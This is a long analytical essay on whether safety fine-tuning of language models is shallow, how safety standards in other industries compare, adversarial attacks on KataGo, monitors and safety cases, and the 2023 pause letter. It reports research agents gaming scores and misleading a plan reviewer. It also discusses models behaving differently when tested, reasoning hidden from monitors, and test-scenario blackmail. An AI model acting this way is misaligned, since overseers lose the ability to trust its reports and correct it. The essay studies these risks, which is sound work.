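Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO is designed to reach the same solution as RLHF, but it trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. After about 6,000 pairs, the average offensiveness score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

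The vectors that promoted swearing had hardly changed. Small adjustments throughout the network had shifted its internal state so that it activated them less often. Lee and colleagues concluded that the abilities from pretraining were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and the researchers could easily bring the offensive language back.

This is good evidence for Russell's view that safety fine-tuning is a patch, but it comes from one small model and one fairly superficial behaviour. Brief training that penalises moving away from the original model is also unlikely to restructure a network, though longer training might change more.

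In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of shallowness in two larger models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They gave each base model and its safety-trained chat version 330 harmful instructions, then made every model begin its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

| Model | Harmful answers, free to begin as it likes | Harmful answers, beginning with an apology |
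|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B, chat | 2.1% | 0% |

Without any safety training, the base models became almost as safe as the chat versions when their answers were made to begin with a refusal. They had learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by refusing usually goes on to refuse. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by teaching a model only to begin with a refusal, and this seems to be roughly what happened. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the base and chat versions gave to each token of a harmful answer, and found the largest differences in the first few tokens.

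The researchers attribute this to training, which rarely covers anything else. In supervised fine-tuning, people don't naturally write answers that go wrong and then correct themselves. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one. The same shortage of rare examples limits the formula.

Later training can also undo some of the effect. Ji and colleagues found that models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining when trained further. Qi and colleagues cite earlier findings that even harmless further training can weaken a model's safety. This matters commercially because many companies adapt a finished model to their own work.

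Researchers have since made the training deeper. Qi and colleagues added examples in which an answer starts with harmful text and then turns into a refusal, which often made the models more resistant to misuse. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training method that suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO across three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, the paper's measure of suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

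*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models recognise harm better than their answers indicate. Partway through an answer, the experimenters inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn, then examined the model's internal state at that point. A simple classifier could tell from that state whether the answer was harmful, and this became easier as the answer got longer. The classifier worked much less well on the model's state at ordinary words. Developers can use this method to check an answer while the model is still writing it, although the check is then another safeguard around the model.

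The shallowness that Qi and colleagues found therefore comes partly from particular training data, which developers can correct. That weakens the charge that fine-tuning must be superficial. But nobody set out to train only the first few tokens, and the chat version of Llama gave no harmful answers in the ordinary test, so its developers could easily have believed that the training went deeper than it did.

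### Changing what the model starts from

Developers can also lower the probability of the unacceptable answer before RLHF begins. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reported in 2023 that the company had reduced the amount of some unwanted material, such as inappropriate erotic content, in the pretraining data.

Lowering the starting probability of bad behaviour is attractive because, in the formula, its effect on the odds multiplies with that of the reward gap, and it works even if the reward model scores bad answers as highly as good ones. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding text about well-behaved AI reduced bad choices from 45% to 9%. This cut the odds by a factor of about eight, as much as an extra 2.1 points of reward gap would with β at 1. If later training then added a gap of 5 in both cases, the rates would be about 0.55% without the added text and 0.07% with it.

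Filtering the training data could in principle reduce the reference model's probability of giving an answer to zero, in which case no reward could raise it again. This is more plausible for specialised facts, such as the steps of an obscure laboratory procedure, than for general dispositions. A model can learn about deceit from novels, and the developer can't remove every text in which someone lies.

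Another approach is to teach a model the reasons for good behaviour as well as which answers are good. A ranking records only that one answer was better than another in one situation. A reason, such as that blackmail wrongs the person it threatens, also applies to situations that no rater has seen. Anthropic's training on stories and principles is encouraging because it made blackmail rarer in a situation that the stories had not covered, and ordinary rankings are least reliable in such situations. But the remaining rate of 19% is high even for a scenario that researchers designed to provoke blackmail, and a model can learn to recite a principle without acting on it.

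### Automating the repairs

Improving fine-tuning also takes much less human work now that AI agents can search for better methods. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. In a larger project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. The project appeared on Anthropic's research blog in August 2026 under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

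For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to two days. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and started again. The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. The researchers combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every test to score above zero. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

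The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a test that the agents never saw, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. This comparison favours the agents, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. The agents did less well elsewhere, closing only 23% to 29% of the gap in some runs on sycophancy.

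About three quarters of the methods trained the small model on answers it had written itself. These methods mostly increased how often the model gave good answers it could already produce, as the formula also describes. When the agents tried to raise the score on only one test, the gains did not carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to commercial practice. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some safety training but not most of it. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%.

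The audit deliberately puts a model in difficult situations, so these scores are not failure rates. A small amount of data can achieve much of what a large training programme does, but even the full programme leaves considerable room for improvement on problems that Anthropic knows about and can measure.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the 39 produced a method that the paper reports as a success. The true number could be higher, since the monitor may share the agents' blind spots. However, Chen and colleagues think the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

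Even honest agents could mislead people. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much safety research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check. Agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers would then trust an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by choosing problems that already have good tests. They say that their results may not extend to research without such tests, and that the agents have no test result to improve when a failure is one nobody has thought of.

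### Whether this is still repair after the fact

In 2024 Russell called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it implies that someone hands researchers a finished AI system and asks them to make it harmless, as if an alien spaceship had landed. He wants developers to build systems whose safety follows from how they are built, and said that if they did this properly, they would not have to do any testing.

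RLHF and the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found fit his description of repair. Each starts with a model that already behaves badly and makes the bad behaviour rarer. Automation speeds up the cycle of finding a fault and training against it but does not change the cycle.

Filtering and reshaping the pretraining data are harder to classify, because developers do this while building the model, so it is not an ordinary repair after the fact. The comparison with an alien spaceship also fails here. Tice and colleagues built four versions of a language model with one difference between them and learned what caused a change in behaviour, which nobody could do with the spaceship. Developers who can run such experiments understand something about the system, even if they can't explain its parameters.

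Still, none of these methods makes a model safe by design in Russell's sense. Someone who chooses better pretraining text can't deduce from that choice how the model will behave and has to train the model to find out. Tice and colleagues' results did not always go in the expected direction.

Russell's stronger claim, that no amount of such work could be enough, doesn't follow from the mathematics or the experiments. The formula allows arbitrarily low failure rates if the reward is right wherever it matters, and researchers have already made training affect later parts of a model's answers. The evidence supports the more limited conclusion that developers can greatly reduce the failures they have found but know much less about the others.

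Later training could also reverse the gains. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, a kind of training that may have contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

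## Whether an opaque system can meet a safety standard

Russell wants AI developers to meet the kind of standard that governments already set for reactors, aircraft and medicines. He told the Senate that in each field a product "must demonstrably meet specified safety criteria" before anyone may sell it. But regulators require very different evidence in the three fields, and they often approve medicines whose workings nobody fully understands.

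### What other industries have to show

In ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), European, Japanese and American regulators agreed on how many people a company should test a drug on before selling it, if the drug treats a long-lasting condition that is not life-threatening. The company usually gives the drug to about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for at least a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the regulators take this as reasonable assurance that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year.

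The 3% matches a standard calculation. Suppose each patient has a probability p of a serious reaction. The chance that n independent patients all escape one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 100 patients, the bound is 3%. If one patient does have a reaction, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

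Trials of this size can miss rare harms. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 22% chance of not appearing among 1,500 people, and ICH does not expect trials to characterise anything rarer. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it also required companies to keep monitoring for harm after a drug went on sale.

*Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective* (Callan, 1997), a staff paper for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the American benchmark for reactor safety. In 1990 the commission approved a target of no more than one accident that damages the core in every 10,000 years of running a reactor. Nobody could show by testing alone that a reactor meets this target, because that would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. Engineers instead list the sequences of failures that could damage the core, such as a pump that stops and a backup that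 fails to start, and estimate how often each sequence would occur.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a much lower figure for airliners. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each way such a failure could arise should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure as a target of one accident in 10 million hours, divided among roughly 100 failures that could cause an accident. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years to demonstrate the one-in-a-billion rate by testing alone.

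| Product | Benchmark | Trouble-free testing needed to show it | Evidence that regulators use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine for long-term use | Serious reactions in at most 3% of patients in a year | 100 patients for a year | Trials, then monitoring after sale |
| Reactor | Core damage at most once in 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years | Analysis of failure sequences |
| Airliner | Each catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours | Analysis of the design, tests and engineering judgement |

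Aircraft makers combine feasible tests with reasoning about the design to show that a system meets the one-in-a-billion limit. Suppose an aircraft has two computers for the same job, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The maker can support that figure by running 100 computers for about four months without a failure. If the two computers fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if one in every thousand failures has a cause that disables both, such as a fire, both will fail about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the allowed rate. The FAA therefore tells makers to pay special attention to events that could damage more than one redundant channel. It also forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, almost regardless of how unlikely it is.

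Regulators are less strict about numbers than Russell's comparison suggests. Callan wrote that his staff used the reactor benchmark without stating how confident they were in the estimates. The FAA could not define scenarios realistic enough to calculate probabilities for some emergency evacuation equipment, so it asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations. For complex software, it also relies on checks of how engineers specified, built and verified the system. These exceptions still depend on engineers being able to inspect a design and explain the purpose of each part.

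Medicines are a better precedent for language models, since a regulator can approve a drug without fully understanding how it works. But the trials support an upper bound of only 3% on the risk of harm, and the drug can't cause a thousand related accidents at once, as copies of one model might.

### What testing a language model can establish

Language models are much easier to test in large numbers than aircraft. To show that no more than one conversation in a million goes wrong, a developer needs about three million conversations without a failure, which a computer can generate. The developer must also check all three million, usually with another model. If that model misses half the failures, the developer needs six million conversations to support the same claim. Even then, a language model that has 100 million conversations a day could fail 100 times a day.

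The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble those the model will have in use. Users who search for failures break this assumption. Suppose one prompt in ten million makes a model explain how to build a weapon. A test of three million randomly chosen prompts has about a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it and share it with others, so the failure rate for attackers is close to 100%.

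Conditions also change after testing. OpenAI found that ordinary instructions and surrounding software could make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but someone who runs the same model with different software could have a failure rate a hundred times higher than the one the developer measured.

Trials must also be independent. The 1,200 agents that shared a message board before the Hugging Face attack amounted to far fewer than 1,200 independent trials, because they copied one another's goals. Testing each agent alone would have revealed little about how they behaved together.

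Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output sometimes mentioned this possibility. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Then only 300,000 of the three million conversations provide any information, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. The developer can't correct for this without knowing the 90% figure. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug can't detect that it is in a trial.

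### The Go program that lost to a strange style

Go offers the clearest example of how misleading an excellent record can be. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave, Russell and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo searches through possible continuations using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. More search makes the program stronger.

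The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, entirely on games against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but could not read the network's parameters. It began by playing random moves against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it started to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points, which ended the game. Once a simple rule kept KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test. Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the repaired program.

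The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. When KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to play much better than any human, the adversary won 97% of games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

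Russell told the Senate that "an average human player" could defeat such programs, but the study did not test average players. Its human player was a Go expert on the research team, who learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have since repeated the method.

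The weakness probably survived because KataGo learned by playing against itself. If both players misjudge rings, neither learns to punish the mistake. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none had exploited these weaknesses. Someone who applied the 3/n rule to all those games would have estimated that KataGo had a very low risk of losing to a weak player. That estimate would have been roughly right for weak players who play normally, but far too low for one who had studied how KataGo misjudges rings.

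### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but after Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, it won 47% of games against a repaired version.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a relative of the networks in language models, to see whether the original design caused the vulnerability. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

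| Defence | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on rings, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on rings, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on rings, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Several adversaries produced these figures. The one that won 91% of games had found a new trick that did not involve a ring, and it did so with 6% of the computing power spent on the defended program. The others still used rings but varied their size or shape in ways that people would find no harder to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise the examples without learning the general idea.

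The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defended program examined 4,096 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, so they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

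This supports Russell's claim that repairs may leave related failures in place, but Go differs from language in important ways. The attackers could practise for as long as they liked against a program that never changed, while a company that runs a chatbot can block users who keep probing it and update the model when it learns of an attack. On the other hand, Go has a limited set of legal moves and a clear definition of losing, and Tseng and colleagues argue that systems with more open-ended tasks will probably be harder to defend.

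### Looking inside, and adding a monitor

Opacity is a matter of degree, and researchers are trying to reduce it. Russell compared mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms, to neuroscience with better instruments. The field has made progress since he testified, including the discovery in GPT-4o of an internal feature linked to bad behaviour.

Finding one harmful mechanism does not rule out others, though, and a high-confidence statement has to cover those too. In the Go study, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in a position with a ring and in a nearly identical one where a single stone broke the ring. A few channels in the network's 26th layer responded very differently, and earlier layers showed nothing comparable. Training against the attack had changed the same channels. So the researchers had found roughly where the weakness lay, and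 the training had apparently changed the right part of the network, but variations on the attack still worked.

Interpretability may be more useful as part of a second safeguard, like the second computer on an aircraft. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, and a monitor misses one dangerous answer in 100. If these failures are independent, a dangerous answer reaches a user once in a million conversations. The developer could support the two figures with about 30,000 conversations without a dangerous answer and 300 dangerous answers that the monitor caught, far fewer than the three million conversations needed to test the whole system directly. This is probably the most promising way to show that an opaque system has a low failure rate, because nobody has to understand how either part works.

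As with the aircraft, the combined failure rate depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. The harmful answers that a model's safety training fails to prevent may be the ones that look harmless, and a monitor trained on similar text could miss half of them. The combined failure rate would then be one in 20,000. An attacker can also search for a prompt that gets past both the training and the monitor.

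A monitor can read the model's internal state, its answers or the reasoning it writes before answering. An advantage of written reasoning is that people can read it too. The Hugging Face agents' reasoning contained plenty that a monitor would have flagged, but OpenAI was not running one on those tests. Aircraft engineers call a fault like this missing monitor latent, because it stays hidden until something else goes wrong. The FAA expects manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures as far as is practical.

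A monitor can only read what the model writes, which may not be what drives its behaviour. Training could widen this gap. If a developer penalises a model whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by leaving out the incriminating sentences, and training reinforces both equally. Developers can reduce this risk by not training on the monitor's alarms, but then they give up an obvious way to correct the behaviour they find.

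### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a specific use and setting. The developer divides the overall safety claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The evidence can include tests, monitors, findings about the model's internals and restrictions on what it can do.

A developer could make quite a strong safety case for a limited use even if nobody understands the model. Suppose a shop's chatbot can only look up an order, issue a refund of up to $50 or pass the customer to a person. Ordinary software rejects every other command, so the developer can argue that the chatbot will not break into other computers. Engineers can inspect and test that software in the usual way. The model could still insult a customer or grant refunds it shouldn't, but the damage would be limited.

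The same argument is much weaker for an agent that can write and run its own programs. If OpenAI had written a safety case for its cyberattack test, a reviewer might have asked which services the agents shared and why the agents could not use them to send messages. Safety cases are useful because they make people state such assumptions. But a safety case cannot be better than its evidence, and a developer who has overlooked a route out of the test environment will probably leave it out of the safety case too.

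Today, a developer could perhaps make a high-confidence statement about certain kinds of harm from a tightly restricted system. None of these methods yet supports such a statement about a general-purpose assistant that anyone can try to attack, or about an agent with broad access to computers. Better monitors could change this, mostly by making failures less likely to cause harm, since the model itself would stay opaque.

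### Giant birds

Russell responds that developers created this difficulty when they chose to build AI this way. In his 2024 talk, he illustrated this with an imaginary history of aviation. The Wright brothers build their aeroplane, but a rival industry breeds larger and larger birds. When the birds' wingspans reach 150 to 200 feet, they can carry passengers, and investors abandon the aeroplane. The breeders ask the FAA to certify their birds. The FAA replies that in every test the birds have eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, and tells the breeders to come back when they can prove that accidents will be very rare. Instead, the breeders lobby Congress to abolish the rules.

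Russell is right that a technology's inability to meet a safety standard is no argument against the standard. Suppose people travelled on giant birds, and nobody could show that the birds would not eat them. The passengers would be in just as much danger whether the problem was bad engineering or the nature of birds.

People have relied on animals they did not understand for thousands of years. Riders can't prove that a horse won't bolt, so they judge it by its breeding, training and past behaviour. Airliners depend on human pilots, whose brains are also opaque, and the FAA counts the crew's response to a detected failure as one of the ways to make an aircraft safe. An opaque component can therefore be acceptable if other parts of the system limit the harm it can do.

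This is a reasonable argument for chatbots with limited powers, but it doesn't extend easily to more capable systems. People have long experience of how horses and pilots fail. When one pilot makes a mistake, the others don't all make it the same day, whereas a prompt that defeats one copy of a language model will probably defeat the others. And horses don't become much more capable from year to year, so past experience with them remains a good guide.

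### Building from parts that people understand

The aeroplane in Russell's story stands for AI that people can analyse. One version, which he calls well-founded AI, combines components with precise meanings according to known rules, so that engineers can work out how the whole system will behave. In the talk, Russell gave probabilistic programming as an example. To diagnose a faulty pump, a programmer would write down how common each fault is and what sensor readings it tends to produce. The program would then calculate the probability of each fault from the actual readings. If it gave a bad diagnosis, an engineer could look for the assumption that caused it.

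Good structure does not help much if an important component remains opaque. Russell described AlphaGo to the Senate as a traditional game-playing program with neural networks as components, and KataGo has a similar design. KataGo's search method is well understood, but the network that evaluates positions is not. Searching ten million positions did not reliably correct the network's errors in evaluating rings of stones.

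Russell's formal oracles deal with this problem by limiting the opaque component to choosing among valid steps in an argument. A neural network could make the choice without anyone understanding how, because its worst mistake would be a step that leads nowhere. Russell thinks these systems would be reasonably easy to prove safe because they can only derive true consequences from what people give them.

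That guarantee has limits. If the starting assumptions are false, the conclusions may be false too. Correct conclusions can also be dangerous, for example if they show someone how to make a better poison. Much of what people want from language models, such as help with a difficult letter, is not a matter of deduction. Questions in ordinary English also have to be translated into formal terms. The best available tool for that is probably a language model, and if it changes the question, even a correct proof won't answer what the user asked.

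The main objection is that none of these alternatives can do nearly as many things as language models can. Russell conceded to the Senate that other approaches to safety by design were "less well developed" than RLHF and constitutional AI. He added that research on proving software correct overlapped only slightly with AI research.

Russell's own account of the field's history strengthens the objection. He told the senators that for most of its history AI did resemble aeronautics, because researchers built systems from components they had analysed and could mostly predict the results. Over the preceding decade, deep learning, which corresponds to the birds in his analogy, overtook this approach because it could do more, despite the earlier approach's head start of several decades. It reached roughly human-level performance in tasks such as speech recognition and translation.

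Russell could reply that language models outperformed their rivals when nobody had to prove that a system was safe. If regulators had required proof, companies would have had a reason to spend their billions on systems that people can analyse. Those systems might also improve faster now that computers are more powerful and language models can help to write the formal descriptions they need. But nobody knows how far they would get or how long it would take. A government that required Russell's standard today would take most language models out of use before anyone had built analysable systems that could do the same work. Russell told the senators "so be it" if providers cannot show that their systems meet the criteria.

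## The 2023 pause letter and the reasons given for signing it

Four months before Russell told the senators "so be it", he signed an open letter with a more modest demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier.

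### What the letter asked for

The signatories wanted a pause that included every major developer and that outsiders could verify. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If the companies did not pause quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The signatories also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

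The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that people could keep using systems already on the market during the pause and that most AI research would continue. The request concerned only the very few companies that could train anything larger than GPT-4.

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Russell, Bengio and the heads of several non-profit groups. The other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign. The letter's main condition is that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. They must have stronger grounds for confidence when the possible effects are larger. This condition resembles Russell's later demand for high-confidence statements, but the letter sets no acceptable failure rate and describes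 no test.

Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, also signed, as did Andrew Critch, a research scientist at Berkeley. The prominent signatories included three researchers at DeepMind, one of the few companies that could train such models. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The earliest lists were unreliable because pranksters added false names before the institute improved its checks.

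### Russell's reasons

Russell explained his position in the Guardian on 2 April, arguing that companies had let loose systems with abilities beyond human capacity and that governments must step in if the companies refuse to see the risks. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023) summarises the article.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes an exchange from the article in which Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, who led a study of GPT-4 at Microsoft, whether the model had developed internal goals and was using them to choose its output. Bubeck replied, "We have no idea." In May, Russell told CNN (2023) that nobody knew whether language models reason or what goals they might have learned.

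The reason Russell gave in the Guardian for signing the letter does not depend on GPT-4 having any goals, so someone who rejected his theory about imitation could still have signed for the same reason.

His second reason was that developers could not control what they were releasing to hundreds of millions of people. In a Science Friday radio interview, *An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities*, he cited OpenAI's 29% figure as evidence, but wrongly applied it to forbidden requests, such as how to make chemical weapons, where OpenAI had reported a much larger improvement.

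Russell also told the World Economic Forum that a pause would let regulation catch up, because governments were moving more slowly than the technology. He argued that a pause would help the industry too. After the Chernobyl disaster, he said, the number of new nuclear plants commissioned each year fell by a factor of about ten. Nuclear power had other problems, including its cost, but a serious accident can do an industry more damage than a delay would.

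Russell took a less encouraging lesson from genetic engineering. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restrict some of their experiments. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, wrote in 2008 that it is too late to regulate a new technology once commercial interests dominate the discussion. Russell quoted this as a reason to hurry. But Microsoft and Google were already racing to add language models to their search engines when the letter appeared, so by Berg's test the letter may have come too late.

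Russell told Science Friday that the major governments had arguably already endorsed the request by adopting the OECD's principles on AI. This was a stretch, because the principles are not legally binding and require that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk", a weaker standard than safety beyond a reasonable doubt.

At the time he was "not too concerned" about GPT-4 going rogue and worried more about misuse. He imagined someone using a model to write a million articles in a morning, each tailored to weaken one reader's support for Ukraine. If a tenth of them worked, the person could send out 50 million that afternoon.

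He feared that humans might lose control of GPT-4's successors, which explains why the letter was about training new models rather than withdrawing old ones. He noted that many people were trying to fix language models' weakness in long-term planning, for instance by using the conversation as a record of the plan so far. Reasoning models and agents now do something very similar, so he was right not to treat the weakness as permanent.

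### Why other people signed

Struckman and Kupiec, computer science students at MIT, emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, including professors of computer science and law, a neuroethicist and company executives.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory admitted not having read the whole letter. A large majority did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe.

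Most had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter would give "some cover" to companies that wanted to be careful. Joe Kwon, a researcher, said he would be happy if it drew attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

The signatories' worries included phishing emails, fake kidnappings with cloned voices, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the growing power of a few companies. They agreed more about the cause, which was that companies were too quick to release systems that nobody understood. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, pointed out that a civil engineer with a new way to build bridges would not simply build one and let the public try it. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the approach "bad engineering".

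The interviews therefore support Russell's points about opacity and about borrowing standards from other industries. None of the people quoted argues that a model acquires human goals by imitating human text. Barto was worried about the King Midas problem.

This was a student paper for an MIT course, and nobody peer reviewed it. Three quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and those who did may have had more doubts to explain than the rest. The sample also leaves out anyone who refused to sign and nearly everyone who signed later. The paper can show that the early signatories had varied motives, but not how common each motive was among the tens of thousands who signed.

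### The objections

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a response titled "A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks". The Future of Life Institute replied that it was also deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that people could work on both kinds of risk. The interviews support this reply, since many signatories cared mainly about harms that had already begun.

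But a pause in training would have done little about those harms. As an example of an immediate risk, Russell told Science Friday about a Belgian man who had reportedly taken his own life after a chatbot encouraged him. That chatbot was already in use, and the pause would not have removed it. The letter's other proposals, such as liability, were more relevant to the man's case, but the public argued mostly about the pause.

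Other critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute suggested using the amount of computation used in training, which most researchers accepted as a rough measure of a model's power. But OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could have set the limit accurately.

The measure also becomes less useful over time. Suppose developers learn each year to train an equally capable model with half the computation. After six months, a limit fixed at GPT-4's level would allow a model as good as one that had previously needed 1.4 times as much computation. After three years, it would allow one as good as a model that had needed eight times as much. An approximate threshold was therefore good enough for a short pause, but it would have needed regular revision during a long one.

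In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist spending a year at OpenAI to work on AI safety, asked why the pause should last six months and not six weeks or six years. He also asked how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. A colleague who had signed told him that researchers had written papers on the safety of ChatGPT, but GPT-4 made them obsolete a few months later. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into academic conferences. The colleague had a point, though, because researchers can't learn much about a model's safety if its successor always arrives before they finish.

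Aaronson thought people who expect AI to kill everyone had a more consistent answer. They would end the pause only when someone could explain mathematically why a system would do nothing bad, and they regarded six months as far too short but better than nothing. Russell's position is closer to theirs than it appears from the letter. He wants proof that a system is safe and believes nobody can supply it for a large language model. If governments had applied the letter's condition as strictly as he would, the pause on larger language models would have had no end date. Many of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed would probably not have signed a letter calling for such a pause.

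One reader of Aaronson's blog wrote that a pause in America would give China a six-month head start. Another, Henry Kautz, expected a government moratorium to last longer than six months and to cut off funding for American and European research for years. The institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. The first argument holds only if the pause ends on time, which Kautz doubted.

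Russell told the World Economic Forum that people say "but China" as if it wins every argument. He considered it illogical to do something harmful because someone else will. He also said that many people read the rules China had announced as a ban on language models, because the rules required true output, which no language model can guarantee. Chinese companies have since released many language models, so this part of his answer has not held up.

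The signatories tried to deal with rivals by asking for a pause that covered everyone and could be verified by outsiders, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they did not explain how verification would work. Russell suggested to Science Friday that the handful of companies that make the necessary chips could design them not to run any program without a safety certificate. Chipmakers could hardly have done this within six months, and someone would first have had to work out how to certify a program.

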